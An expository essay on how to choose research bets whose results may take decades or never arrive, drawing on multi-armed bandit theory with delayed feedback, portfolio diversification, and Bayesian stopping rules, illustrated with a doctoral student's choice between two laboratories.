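# Choosing a research bet when the result may take decades or never come

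## The choice and the two standard rules for it

A research bet is a commitment of years of work to one line of research whose worth nobody knows at the start. Most scientists make at least one, when they choose a doctoral subject, and funders and laboratory heads keep making them for as long as they hold the job. Standard theory offers two rules for choosing under uncertainty. The first is to try several options and shift towards those that do well. The second is to divide the stake so that no single failure is ruinous. Both rules come from fields where outcomes usually appear fairly soon, such as drug trials and the stock market, but in research they often take much longer or never appear.

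A doctoral student in biology might have offers from two laboratories. In the first, she would measure how a family of known drugs acts on one enzyme. Each drug takes about a year and yields a publishable result, and after three or four of them she would have a fair idea whether the work was going anywhere. The second laboratory is looking for a single cause behind several diseases of old age. Finding that cause may take thirty years, and it may not exist. After a year without success, she would find it hard to know whether there was nothing to find or she had been looking in the right place and had bad luck. "Try it and see" is therefore good advice about the first laboratory, but it is not clear what she would learn by trying the second.

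### Trying options and learning from them

Statisticians model the first piece of advice as a bandit problem, in which someone chooses repeatedly among several options and learns how good an option is only by trying it. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, and the options are called arms. *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation* (Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv, 2024) traces the problem to a 1933 paper by William Thompson on clinical trials. For example, a doctor has two drugs for the same illness, and drug A has done slightly better so far. Giving the next patient drug A is exploitation, which means choosing the option that now looks best. Giving drug B is exploration. That patient will probably do a little worse, but the doctor learns something that may help later patients.

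Regret is the payoff lost compared with always having chosen the best option. Because payoffs are uncertain, it is calculated from expected values, which are averages of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Suppose drug A cures 40% of patients and drug B cures 60%. Over 100 patients, a doctor who knew this would give everyone drug B and expect 60 cures. A doctor who alternates between the drugs expects 50, a regret of 10. A doctor who settles on drug A after some misleading early cases expects 40, a regret of 20, which keeps growing by one cure for every five patients. Under a good rule, regret per patient shrinks towards zero as the number of patients grows. Doctors can't calculate their regret during treatment, because they would need to know the cure rates that the trial is meant to discover.

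For a long time mathematicians doubted that anyone could find the best rule. In *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, Weber retells a story about a mathematician who was told that the problem had been solved and replied that it was not the kind that can be solved. John Gittins and Jones had solved it in a paper read at a meeting in Budapest in 1972. Their method gives each arm a number, now called the Gittins index, and the chooser always pulls the arm with the highest number.

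Weber explains the number through a gambler who may play one arm, at a fixed charge per pull, and may stop at any time. The index is the highest charge at which the gambler would still start playing. Equivalently, it is the sure payment per round that would leave the gambler indifferent between the payment and the arm. Because the gambler can quit a bad arm after a few charges and keep profiting from a good one for a long time, a little-known arm can be worth more than its expected payoff. In Weber's example, one drug has worked in 2 patients out of 5 and another in 6 out of 13. For a doctor who began with no opinion, the expected success rates are 43% and 47%. The first drug still has the higher index, because with only five patients tested, its true success rate could more easily turn out to be much higher than expected.

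The index of an arm depends on that arm alone, so a problem with ten arms splits into ten small ones. This works only if the arms are independent, so that pulling one gives no information about the others, and if an arm doesn't change while it isn't being pulled. The index had a reputation for being very hard to compute, but Edwards (2019) provides a general method and free software for the common cases.

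The value of exploration depends on how much future there is. The theory expresses this through a discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a payoff for each round of delay. At a factor of 0.75, the present round and all later ones together are worth four rounds at full value; at 0.9 they are worth ten. The least-tried arm in the published tables has an expected success rate of one half. Its index is 0.62 at a factor of 0.75, according to figures that *Gittens Index* (2019) quotes from Gittins's 1979 paper, and 0.70 at 0.9 in Weber's table. If the alternative is a sure 0.65 per round, the chooser should therefore take it at a factor of 0.75 but try the arm at 0.9.

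In *On the Optimal Amount of Experimentation in Sequential Decision Problems*, Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2018) add up what an optimal chooser loses, over all rounds, by not taking the option that looks best at the time. With a discount factor of δ, the expected total is at most δ/(1−δ) times the gap between the best and the worst payoff the chooser could expect, which is 3 times the gap at δ = 0.75 and 9 times at δ = 0.9. Because this limit is finite, the chooser eventually stops experimenting and stays with one arm for good. Lizzeri and colleagues note that in the classical problem even an optimal chooser has some probability of ending up on the inferior project.

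Weber lists dividing research time among open problems as one use of the index, and his formula for jobs of known length can be roughly applied to the student's choice. A job that takes t years and then pays r has an index of rβ^t(1−β)/(1−β^t), where β is the yearly discount factor. Suppose the slow laboratory were certain to succeed after exactly thirty years. Without discounting, its result would rank equal to the yearly ones if it were worth thirty of them. At β = 0.97 it would have to be worth about 48, and at 0.9 about 200. Heavy discounting alone can therefore rank a slow line of research below the yearly ones, even when it is certain to succeed. The student's main difficulty, though, is that she doesn't know how long the slow work will take or whether it will succeed.

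### Spreading the stake

Diversification means dividing resources among several bets. *Portfolio Selection* (Markowitz, 1952) gave the idea its standard mathematical form. The expected value of a mixture of bets is the weighted average of their expected values, so no mixture can have a higher expected value than the best single bet. Anyone who cares only about expected value should therefore put everything on that bet. The case for diversifying has to come from a dislike of uncertainty. Markowitz measured uncertainty by the variance, which is the average squared distance between the payoff and its expected value.

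Suppose a chooser splits a stake equally among n independent bets, each with the same expected value and the same variance s². Cutting a bet to 1/n of its size divides its variance by n². The variances of independent bets add up, so the whole has a variance of n × s²/n², or s²/n, as Wharton's *Portfolio Variance with Many Risky Assets* derives, and its expected value is unchanged. *General Proof that Diversification Pays* (Samuelson, 1967) shows that the equal split is best for every risk-averse person, meaning anyone to whom each further unit of gain matters less than the one before. The proof requires finite variance, which some heavy-tailed returns, where a few rare successes make up most of the total, lack.

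Real bets tend to fail together. A portfolio of sixty railway shares, in Markowitz's example, is less well diversified than one of the same size spread over railways, utilities, mines and factories, since a bad year for one railway is usually a bad year for the others. Let c be the correlation between any two of the bets, 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always move together. Each pair now adds a shared term, and the variance of the equal split becomes

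c·s² + (1 − c)·s²/n.

As n grows, the second part shrinks toward zero and the first stays the same. *Limits to diversification* (Krause) derives the same floor for bets of unequal risk, where it equals the bets' average covariance (covariance is correlation before it is scaled by the standard deviations). *Markowitz Revisited* (Markowitz, 1976) calls this result the "law of the average covariance".

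For example, if each bet yields either 10 or nothing with equal probability, its expected value is 5 and its variance is 25.

| Number of equal bets | Variance if independent | Variance if correlation is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 10 |
| 25 | 1 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 5.2 |

The expected payoff is 5 in every row. With a correlation of 0.2, moving from one bet to four removes 15 of the 25 units of variance, and adding another ninety-six removes fewer than 5 more. Krause notes that finding and assessing each bet takes resources, so a few weakly related bets may be better than many. A laboratory with twenty-five projects that all rest on one disputed theory of disease is almost as poorly diversified as an investor who owns only railway shares.

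Spreading lowers risk by dividing a fixed stake, and people often confuse this with adding more bets. Samuelson's *Risk and Uncertainty* describes a colleague who refused a single coin toss that would win him $200 or lose him $100, but offered to take a hundred of them. Samuelson answered that a hundred tosses at full size add risk, up to a possible loss of $10,000. Dividing one stake into a hundred tosses, each to win $2 or lose $1, lowers the risk. A researcher who divides a career among several lines is at least dividing a single stake, because a career is a fixed number of years. A funder who doubles the budget to back twice as many projects is adding full-size bets, as the colleague proposed.

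### What both rules take for granted

The two rules suit a world in which choices repeat, results arrive and mistakes can be undone. The bandit problem assumes all three, since there is always another patient, every treatment shows its effect, and a drug the doctor dropped is still available later. The same assumptions are harder to see in portfolio theory, because Markowitz's investor chooses only once, with beliefs already formed. But those beliefs come from observation, and his first suggestion is to estimate returns and covariances from past ones, which requires many earlier results. Holding many bets at once takes the place of repeated choices, and an investor can normally undo a mistake by selling a bad share. Where selling is impossible, as in Samuelson's wager, which nobody can leave halfway, the variance formula still holds, but safety then depends on each stake being small.

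Research can break every one of these assumptions. With a feedback lag, the time between doing the work and learning whether it was worth doing, the lesson of one choice comes too late to inform the next several. Some versions of the bandit problem address this difficulty directly. A missing result, one that never arrives within the period the decision-maker cares about, provides no lesson. If a choice is irreversible, the decision-maker can't abandon a little-tried arm that does badly, and the option to abandon it is what made that arm worth more than its expected payoff. And when each bet takes a decade, nobody can place enough of them to sample widely or to let good and bad luck average out.

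The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. A line of research is sound if it can succeed at all, and the student's slow line, the search for a single cause, has a 30% chance of being sound. If it is sound, its breakthrough rate λ, the chance per year that the work succeeds, is one in 30. Otherwise the rate is zero. The student's career lasts 40 years. This problem has the same form as what Lizzeri and colleagues call a pure good news setting, in which a good project produces a conclusive signal at a steady rate and a bad one never produces any, so the chooser slowly loses confidence while no signal arrives.

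If the line is sound, the chance of no breakthrough in 40 years is e^(−40/30), or about 26%, so the chance of success is 74%. Multiplying by the 30% chance that the line is sound gives an overall chance of 22%. If she would get one ordinary result a year at the other laboratory, and she values early and late results alike, the slow line has the higher expected value only if the breakthrough is worth more than about 180 ordinary results. This assumes she stays all 40 years whatever happens. If a hundred students did so, each on a separate line with these odds, about 22 would make the breakthrough, about 70 would spend their careers on an unsound line, and about 8 would work on a sound line without success. No one could tell the 8 from the 70 by their records at retirement.

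## Learning when results come late or not at all

In the standard bandit problem, a doctor sees how one patient fares before treating the next. *Multi-Armed Bandit Problems with Delayed Feedback* (Guha, Munagala and Pál, 2010) traces the first attempt to drop this assumption to the 1960s and credits online advertising with reviving interest in it. A website owner has to choose adverts for thousands of visitors before learning whether the first one bought anything. Later theorems show that delay worsens results surprisingly little when there are many choices to make and the delay is short compared with the time they cover, but a research career usually meets neither condition.

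### The price of waiting

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) proves that when each arm has a fixed average payoff, delay adds to regret instead of multiplying it. The method places an ordinary bandit algorithm inside a wrapper. Whenever the algorithm selects an arm, the wrapper gives it an unused result from earlier pulls of that arm or, if there is none, keeps pulling the arm until a result arrives. The algorithm therefore runs just as it would without delay, and the only added regret comes from surplus pulls whose results are still outstanding. For each arm, this added regret is at most the arm's gap (how far its average payoff falls below the best arm's) times the largest number of its results outstanding at any moment.

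If no result takes longer than 1,000 rounds, no more than 1,000 results can be outstanding at once, however long the game lasts. If delays have no upper limit but average 1,000 rounds, the expected peak number of outstanding results is at most about 1,264 over a million rounds and 1,287 over ten million, according to the formula of Joulani and colleagues.

A fixed penalty for delay matters little to a website because it is spread over many visitors. Suppose 5% of visitors sign up on one version of a page and 6% on another, and each result arrives 1,000 visitors late. The delay loses at most 10 sign-ups, while showing the worse page to all of a million visitors would lose 10,000. Now suppose each round is a year in one person's 40-year career, and results arrive 25 years late. The same bound allows a penalty of 25 years' worth of the gap between the better and worse options, while choosing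 the worse option every year would lose only 40. With a lag of 50 years, the bound exceeds the worst possible loss and guarantees nothing.

Guha and colleagues found a policy that earns at least a constant fraction of the best possible payoff, but their guarantee has a similar limit. It requires the delay to be small compared with T/log T, where T is the number of rounds. For 40 yearly rounds, T/log T is about 11. They also explain that the Gittins index fails under delay because results from old pulls keep arriving, so what is known about an arm can change while nobody is pulling it. A full description of an arm must record which past pulls still have results outstanding, and a lag of 25 rounds allows more than 33 million combinations.

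No method can remove the penalty for delay. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) points out that if no results arrive for the first d rounds, the chooser has no evidence for ranking the arms and can do no better than pick blindly. The best current bound, from *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025), comes close to this minimum. Its penalty is, up to logarithmic factors, the largest number of outstanding results times the average gap. This improves on the 2013 bound by a factor of about the number of arms, but it is still what someone would lose by choosing at random until the first results came in.

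In a linear bandit, arms share measurable features, so a result from one arm also gives information about others. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) shows that, if delay does not depend on payoff, this shared information does not reduce the penalty for delay, which is still the largest average delay of any arm.

The chooser's actions while waiting do matter. A common algorithm always pulls the arm with the highest plausible payoff. Lancewicki and colleagues show that when results are delayed, this algorithm can keep pulling one arm long after it has made enough pulls to judge it, then do the same with the next, so its penalty grows with the number of arms. Rotating evenly among the arms and dropping those that prove worse avoids this. In their simulation with twenty arms, rotation did better once the delay reached about 200 rounds.

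### Results that never arrive

An average delay is useless as a measure once some results never arrive, because a single infinite delay makes the average infinite. Lancewicki and colleagues therefore use quantiles. The quantile d(q) is the time by which a share q of results has arrived, so d(0.5) is the median delay. If the delay has nothing to do with the payoff, the results that do arrive are a fair sample of all of them, and the chooser can learn from these and ignore the rest. Constants aside, regret is then at most

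R/q + d(q),

where R is the regret without delay. The first term grows because a chooser who sees only a share q of the results needs 1/q times as many pulls to learn as much.

The bound holds for every q, so the lowest value applies. Suppose half of all results arrive within 2 rounds and 90% within 20. If R is 10, relying on the quick half gives 2 × 10 + 2 = 22, while waiting for 90% gives about 31. If R is 100, waiting is better because it gives about 131, while relying on the quick half gives 202. In the paper's packet-loss case, a result arrives at once with probability p or never. Regret is then about R/p, so if only one result in ten arrives, learning takes ten times as many trials. A website can run that many trials, but a researcher who completes four or five major projects cannot.

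These bounds also assume that each arm's average payoff stays fixed, whereas a line of research can become more or less promising as neighbouring fields change. The adversarial setting covers such cases by allowing payoffs to follow any sequence. In this setting, delay multiplies regret. Joulani and colleagues handle a constant delay of τ rounds by running τ + 1 copies of an algorithm in turn. Each copy receives the result of its last choice before it chooses again, but it learns from only a fraction of the rounds. If regret without delay grows as the square root of the number of rounds, total regret rises by a factor of √(τ + 1), or ten for a delay of 99 rounds.

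In this setting a single very late result can weaken the guarantee, because the algorithm has to learn slowly enough to cope with the longest delay. *Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandits with Unrestricted Delays* (Thune, Cesa-Bianchi and Seldin, 2019) solves this with a wrapper called Skipper, which discards every result that takes longer than a chosen threshold. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so each discarded round adds at most 1 to regret, and discarding a hundred late results out of a million adds at most 100. If a round is a ten-year project, however, discarding one result loses a quarter of the results from a forty-year career. The proof also assumes that the delay doesn't depend on the arm chosen. If the ambitious lines of research are the slow ones, Skipper will discard most of their results.

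### When good results take longest

Learning is harder still when the delay depends on the payoff, because the results so far are then a biased sample. Suppose 60 of 100 projects on a bold line will succeed, and 40 of 100 on a safe line. All the safe line's results and the bold line's failures are known within a year, but the bold line's successes take ten years. After five years, the bold line's record is 40 failures and no successes, and the safe line's is 40 successes and 60 failures. Anyone who compares the results to date will choose the safe line.

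Lancewicki and colleagues simulated this kind of bias with three arms and 60,000 rounds. Successes on the best arm and failures on the other two took 5,000 rounds to appear. The standard elimination method dropped the best arm and never returned to it, so its regret kept growing for the rest of the run. Lancewicki and colleagues' method gives every arm two estimates, a high one that counts each missing result as a success and a low one that counts it as a failure. It drops an arm only if that arm's high estimate is below another arm's low estimate by more than a margin for chance. The bold line's high estimate would be 60% and its low estimate 0%, so this method would keep it.

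When delay and payoff are related, the wait is longer. The guarantee then depends on how long it takes for all but a certain share of the results to arrive, where that share is a quarter of the gap in average payoff between the options. For a gap of 0.2, that means waiting for 95% of the results, whereas half is enough when delay and payoff are unrelated.

In an extreme case, the delay is itself the payoff, as when a website's owner wants visitors to stay on a page as long as possible. *Delay as Payoff in MAB* (Schlisselberg, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) showed that the penalty then depends on the second-longest average delay. If three lines of work always take 5, 20 and 30 years, and longer is better, nobody can tell the 20-year line from the 30-year one until year 20, because neither has produced anything before then. If shorter were better, the chooser would start learning in year 5, and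 the penalty would depend on the shortest delay.

In many settings, a success that hasn't been reported looks the same as a failure. A shop, for example, hears from customers who buy but not from those who decide against it. *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* (Manegueu, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) studies this case. If an option always succeeds but its results never arrive, it produces the same data as one that always fails. If the best option also has the slowest results, it looks worse than the others for a while, and only a patient chooser will find it.

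How patient to be depends on how many successes may still be outstanding. The PatientBandits algorithm needs a limit on this in advance: a number α such that the share of results still missing after m rounds is below m^(−α). With α at 0.2, as many as 48% of results could be missing after 40 rounds and 25% after 1,000. When α is below one half, the worst-case regret of any algorithm over T rounds grows at least as fast as T^(1−α), here T^0.8, compared with √T without delay. Over a limited number of rounds, a learner provably cannot, in general, make up for not knowing α, so the chooser has to know from some other source how late a success can be.

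A result from November 2026 is more hopeful. Lancewicki and colleagues had left open whether a method's regret could avoid depending on the best arm's delay without adding a separate term for the delay of every other arm. *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (Han, 2026) gives a method that does so, with some extra logarithmic factors in its regret. The method counts every missing result as a success and keeps the lowest score each arm has had. Bad arms' scores fall as their failures come in, so the method works even if the best arm never returns a result. In the example of the two lines, the bold line scores 60%, its true success rate, because only its successes are missing.

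The method works only if the failures of the worse arms arrive in reasonable time. Han gives an example in which too many never arrive. Two arms each leave unreported a share of their results equal to the gap between their success rates. In one world the unreported results of arm A are all successes and those of arm B all failures, and in the other it is the reverse. The data are the same in both worlds, so every strategy loses a fixed fraction of the payoff in at least one of them, however long the game goes on. Han also constructs a pair of cases with a gap of one eighth in which the worse arm reports more than seven results in eight immediately. Any strategy still has an expected regret of at least T/32 over T rounds in one of the two cases, a quarter of the maximum.

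Even when the condition holds, long delays can make the guarantee worthless in practice. In one of Han's simulations, with 64 arms and 262,144 rounds, results from the 63 worse arms took a quarter of the total time to arrive, equivalent to ten years of a 40-year career. The method's regret was 99.6% of the regret from spreading pulls evenly over all the arms without learning anything.

The student's slow line of research fails Han's condition outright. An unsound line never produces a clear failure. Counting a year without results as success would therefore keep her on an unsound line for forty years, while counting it as failure would make her leave a sound line just as quickly as an unsound one. To do better, she needs some idea of how soon a sound line would produce results, so that each year without them can count as evidence against the line.

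### Seeing results only a few times

Delayed results can also arrive in groups. In a clinical trial, doctors treat many patients at once and see the outcomes together before they plan the next stage. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015) asked in *Batched bandit problems* how much the chooser loses if T patients have to be treated in M batches, which leaves only M − 1 chances to adjust treatment. Their policies give both treatments to equal numbers of patients until one is clearly better, then use only that one. If neither is clearly better when the last batch begins, the policy gives everyone in it the treatment with the higher average result so far, because no later batch could use what further exploration showed.

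Worst-case regret grows roughly as T to the power 1/(2 − 2^(1−M)). The formula comes from balancing two losses.

With one batch, the doctors see no results before they have made every choice. The worst-case loss is proportional to T.

If there are two batches and the first contains t patients, the first batch can add up to about t to the regret when one treatment is much worse. The average of t results has an error of about 1/√t, so the doctors may miss any gap between the treatments smaller than that. Missing a gap of 1/√t adds about T/√t to the regret over the remaining patients. A larger first batch increases the first loss and reduces the second. The two are equal when t = T^(2/3), which makes the regret about T^(2/3).

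With three batches, results come in after t₁ and t₂ patients. By the same reasoning the three possible losses are t₁, t₂/√t₁ and T/√t₂. They are equal when t₁ = T^(4/7) and t₂ = T^(6/7), so regret is about T^(4/7). For a million patients, the doctors should look at the results after about 2,700 patients and again after about 139,000.

| Batches | Corrections | Regret grows as | For T = 1,000,000, constants aside |
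|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | T | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1 | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2 | T^(4/7) | 2,700 |
| 4 | 3 | T^(8/15) | 1,600 |
| One per patient | 999,999 | T^(1/2) | 1,000 |

A single correction removes most of the loss, and three bring it close to the minimum. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extended this to any number of arms and proved that no policy can do substantially better. Choosing when to look next based on earlier results barely helps. The number of batches needed to match full feedback grows only as log log T, where T is the number of patients. For a million patients, log log T is less than 3.

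### How often a career can be corrected

The same count applies to a researcher who stays with each line of research until its result arrives and then chooses again. The table assumes a 40-year career.

| Feedback lag | Years in which a new choice can use a result | Corrections | Share of career before any result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2, 4, 6, … 38 | 19 | 5% |
| 10 years | 10, 20, 30 | 3 | 25% |
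| 25 years | 25 | 1 | 63% |
| 50 years | none | 0 | 100% |

If results take 25 years, a researcher with a 40-year career can correct course only once, and she won't learn what her remaining 15 years of work were worth until ten years after she retires. Overlapping projects help less than they seem to. If results took ten years, a researcher who started a new project every year could change course every year from year 10. But a change in year 11 could draw only on work from year 1, and she would not know until year 21 whether the change had been right.

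The batch results, in which three corrections are nearly as good as continuous feedback, depend on each batch holding many patients. A researcher's batch holds one project, or a few, so those results don't show that a ten-year lag is harmless for her. Suppose projects on one line succeed 60% of the time and projects on another 40%, and she spends ten years on one project in each. The better line succeeds while the worse one fails 36% of the time, the reverse happens 16% of the time, and the two do equally well the other 48%. If she breaks ties with a coin flip, she has a 60% chance of picking the better line for the second half of her career, up from 50% before the twenty years of trials.

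Two hundred researchers, half on each line, would have a probability of over 99% of identifying the better line after a decade. The batch is a good model for them only if their projects succeed or fail independently, as trials of a hundred different compounds might. If the projects on a line tend to fail together, like the railway shares in Markowitz's example, the community learns little more from a hundred results than from one.

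A community also lasts longer than a career. If results take 50 years, a field that lasts 200 years can correct its choices three times. The delay penalty depends on the number of results outstanding. A thousand researchers who each wait 25 years for results have 25,000 working years outstanding, so their total loss is far larger than one person's. But the 25 years before the first results arrive are only a tenth of a community's work over 250 years, compared with 25 years of a 40-year career for an individual. The first generation bears that loss, and later generations benefit.

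The community must also keep track of its past decisions to learn from them. *Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2025) found that a chooser doesn't have to follow up every one. With K options and a fixed delay, it is enough to track about K/log K pending results at a time, or fewer if the delay is short. This holds if the chooser knows how long each result will take or can stop tracking one to make room for another. For a hundred lines of research, the number to track is on the order of 22.

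Forgetting results that have already arrived does more harm. Near-optimal learning is possible with few batches and ample memory, or with little memory and constant feedback. *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with little memory, the number of batches needed must grow in proportion to the number of arms (options) divided by the memory available, because only what the chooser has kept carries over from one batch to the next. The paper's low-memory method keeps a record of the current best arm and compares it with one small group of challengers at a time. A field that compared a hundred lines of research in this way, ten at a time and with a lag of 25 years, would need at least 250 years. If it kept full records of every line, including the failures, it could test all hundred in the first batch.

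## What years without a result tell you

A student who can roughly estimate how soon a sound line of research would succeed can learn something from each year without a result. The usual model of this learning comes from *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005). The chooser has a safe arm, which pays a known amount, and a risky arm, which is permanently either good or bad. A bad risky arm never pays. A good one pays a lump sum at unpredictable moments, λ times a year on average. Economists call this an exponential bandit because the wait for such a payment follows an exponential distribution. The paper mainly concerns several players who share the risky arm and each have a reason to let the others do the experimenting, but the model also fits one person alone. *A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments* (Hudja and Woods, 2024) gives the example of an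 oil executive deciding how long to keep drilling a site that has produced nothing. For the student, the risky arm is the slow line, the safe arm is the laboratory with a publishable result every year, and λ is the breakthrough rate.

### How fast belief should fall

If 300 of 1,000 lines of research that look as promising as hers are sound, and a sound line produces a breakthrough once every 30 years on average, about 85 of the sound lines will succeed within ten years and 215 will not. The 700 unsound lines will produce nothing. After ten years without a result, her line is one of 915, of which 215 are sound, so she should put the chance that it is sound at about 23%. If sound lines produced a breakthrough every 3 years on average, only about 11 would still have no result, and she should put the chance at about 1.5%.

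The general formula needs the chance that a sound line stays silent for t years. Cut the t years into n short periods, each with a chance λt/n of success. The chance that every period fails is (1 − λt/n)^n, which approaches e^(−λt) as the periods get shorter. An unsound line is silent for certain. If p is the belief at the start, Bayes' rule gives the belief after t silent years as

p·e^(−λt) / (p·e^(−λt) + 1 − p).

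A 30% belief that the line is sound means odds of 3 to 7, and t years without a result multiply those odds by e^(−λt). The odds halve every 21 years at the slow rate and every 2 years at the fast one. They never reach zero, so a lack of results can't prove a line unsound.

### When to give up

Let V be the value of the breakthrough and c the cost of a year's work on it, which for the student is the ordinary result she could have had instead. In a short period dt, the work costs c·dt and succeeds with probability λ·dt times her current belief. It is worth doing as long as belief × λ × V is at least c, so she should stop when her belief falls to

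c/(λV).

*Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2015) derives this cutoff belief for a project that needs only one success. Belief in the project can only fall until that success comes, so if the next month of work isn't worthwhile, no later month will be. You therefore only need to consider the next month when deciding whether to continue.

Suppose a breakthrough is worth 200 ordinary results. On the slow line, the cutoff is 30/200, or 15%. To reach it, the odds have to fall from 3:7 to 15:85, which means multiplying them by 0.41. After t years without a result, the odds are multiplied by e^(−t/30), so this takes 26.6 years. On a fast line with the same prior and the same V but a breakthrough rate of one every 3 years, the cutoff is 1.5%, and reaching it takes 10 years without a result.

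| Average wait for a breakthrough on a sound line | Belief after 10 silent years | Cutoff belief | Years to persist | Chance of leaving with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.5% | 1.5% | 10 | 71% |
| 10 years | 14% | 5% | 21 | 74% |
| 25 years | 22% | 12.5% | 27 | 80% |
| 30 years | 23% | 15% | 27 | 82% |
| 50 years | 26% | 25% | 13 | 93% |
| 60 years | 27% | 30% | 0 | does not start |

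When the breakthrough rate is low, a year without a result is weaker evidence against the bet, so belief in it falls more slowly, which is a reason to stay longer. But each further year is also less likely to bring success, so continuing requires a stronger belief, which is a reason to leave sooner. As the rate drops, the years of persistence first rise and then fall. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) found the same pattern in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, where the rate measures a worker's ability. An abler worker gains more from each attempt but also has reason to grow more pessimistic after a failure, so the better researcher may be right to leave first.

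The student should start only if the first year is worthwhile, which on the slow line requires a breakthrough to be worth more than 100 ordinary results. The earlier figure of 180 was for a student who stayed 40 years whatever happened. The figure is lower here because the student can return to ordinary work after a breakthrough or after giving up.

These figures leave out discounting, but Halac and colleagues show that the stopping rule doesn't depend on the discount factor. The cost and the chance of success come in the same year, so discounting shrinks both equally. Discounting does matter if the benefits come later than the breakthrough. With a 20-year delay, a yearly discount factor of 0.97 would cut V from 200 to 109 and persistence on the slow line from 26.6 years to about 3.5.

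The rule also treats the breakthrough as a single event. In the original model a good arm goes on paying, so finding out that it is good has value for every later year. Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, give the cutoff for that case as

rs / ((r + λ)(λh − s) + rs),

where r is the discount rate, s the safe payment per unit of time and h the lump sum. In their experiment the risky arm has the lower expected immediate payment once belief is below 40%, yet a lone player should keep trying it down to 23%. If a sound slow line went on producing breakthroughs worth 200 ordinary results each, a discount rate of 3% a year would give a cutoff of about 8% and 49 years of persistence. The formula has no retirement date in it, so that number suits an institute better than a person.

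### Patience, obstinacy and sunk cost

Suppose two researchers have each spent 20 years on the slow line without a result. The first follows the rule. She has lowered her belief in it from 30% to 18% and will leave in year 27. The second would stay whatever he believed. Until year 27, their records and behavior are the same. Even if he stays longer, an observer couldn't be sure he was being obstinate, because someone who began with a belief of 40% should persist for 40 years. The observer would have to know what each researcher believed at the start and whether the lack of results has changed it.

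Staying too long also does less harm on a slow line than on a fast one. On the slow line, students who stay 40 years unless the breakthrough comes make more breakthroughs, about 22 for every hundred students, compared with 18 for every hundred who follow the rule. After subtracting the years spent, following the rule is worth about 11.4 ordinary results more than never starting, staying 40 years is worth 9.6, and giving up after ten years is worth 7.5. On the fast line, the rule is worth 50 and staying 40 years only 31.

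A sunk cost is one already paid that no present choice can recover. The stopping rule depends on the current belief, the breakthrough rate, the value of success and the cost of the coming year, c, so past years matter only if they have changed one of these. Years without a result lower the belief, which counts against staying. A newcomer who joins the slow line with a belief of 23% should be prepared to give it 17 more years, and so should a veteran whose belief has fallen to 23% after ten years without a result, if the other three quantities are the same for both. If the veteran stays longer because of the ten years she has put in, she is making the sunk-cost mistake. But those years may also have raised her breakthrough rate through practice, or left her less able to do ordinary work, which lowers c.

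In laboratory experiments, people often give up too soon. Hudja and Woods (2024), in *Exploration versus exploitation*, tested the one-person model and varied the prior, the safe payment and the discount factor. Their subjects responded to all three in the right direction, but too weakly to the prior and the safe payment, and they typically explored less than the theory predicted. In Hoelzemann and Klein's experiment, behavior was closer to the theory in groups where each player's risky arm was independent of the others'. Before a success, players in pairs used the risky arm 82% of the time, as predicted, and players in threes used it 84% of the time, against a predicted 85%. Their games lasted about two minutes on average, and the players knew the prior and the rate, so neither experiment is much of a guide to how people judge decades without a result.

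### A bad approach or a hard problem

So far the student has known her breakthrough rate. If she doesn't, years without a result could mean that her approach is bad, or that it is good but the problem is hard. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, works out what she should do.

In Wu's model, a solver wants one breakthrough and begins with no approaches. She can think of a new one at any moment, at a fixed cost. Each approach is valid with the same probability, independently of the rest, and only a valid approach can succeed. The problem is either easy or hard, and valid approaches succeed at a higher rate if it is easy. At each moment the solver has one unit of effort, which she can divide among her approaches. She discounts the future and observes only whether the breakthrough has come.

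If the solver knows how hard the problem is, she should give each approach the same amount of effort before dropping it for a new one, and never go back. She learns nothing about the first approach by working on the second, so the first is still not worth continuing. Wu proves this result with the Gittins index, which requires the approaches to be independent in this way. For the solver, a lower breakthrough rate always means more time on each approach. In the student's case, a very low rate meant she should give up sooner, because her alternative was ordinary work of fixed value. The solver's alternative is another approach to the same problem, which a low rate slows down just as much.

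If the solver doesn't know how hard the problem is, failure on one approach is evidence about all of them. In one of Wu's examples, three approaches in four are valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. Taking Wu's unit of time as a year, a valid approach succeeds after half a year on average if the problem is easy and a year if it is hard. Starting a new approach costs a tenth of the value of success. The best policy is to work on the first approach for 1.06 years and then on the second for 1.06 years. If neither has succeeded, the solver splits her effort equally between the two until year 2.25, when she starts a third.

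The solver returns to the first approach because her beliefs change according to Bayes' rule. When she leaves it, the probability that it is valid has fallen from 75% to 41%, and the probability that the problem is hard has risen from 50% to 60%. Failure on the second approach raises the probability that the problem is hard to 69%. On a hard problem, even a valid approach would often have failed by now, so the first failure becomes weaker evidence against the first approach. The probability that the first approach is valid therefore rises to 43%, although she has done no more work on it.

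That small rise is not enough to explain the return, because even a valid approach is slow when the problem is hard. As Wu points out, the expected rate of success on the first approach falls while the solver works on the second. In the example it falls only from 0.518 to 0.516 a year, while the expected rate on a new approach falls from 1.05 to 0.98. A new approach is still more productive, but it costs money to start, and the solver now expects less from it. For a while it is better to keep working on the old approaches.

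The general policy follows the same pattern. The solver always works on the approaches that have had the least effort, because those are the most likely to be valid whether the problem is easy or hard. Before starting each new approach, she brings all the existing ones up to the same level of effort, and that level rises each time. She therefore alternates between working only on the newest approach and spreading her effort over all of them.

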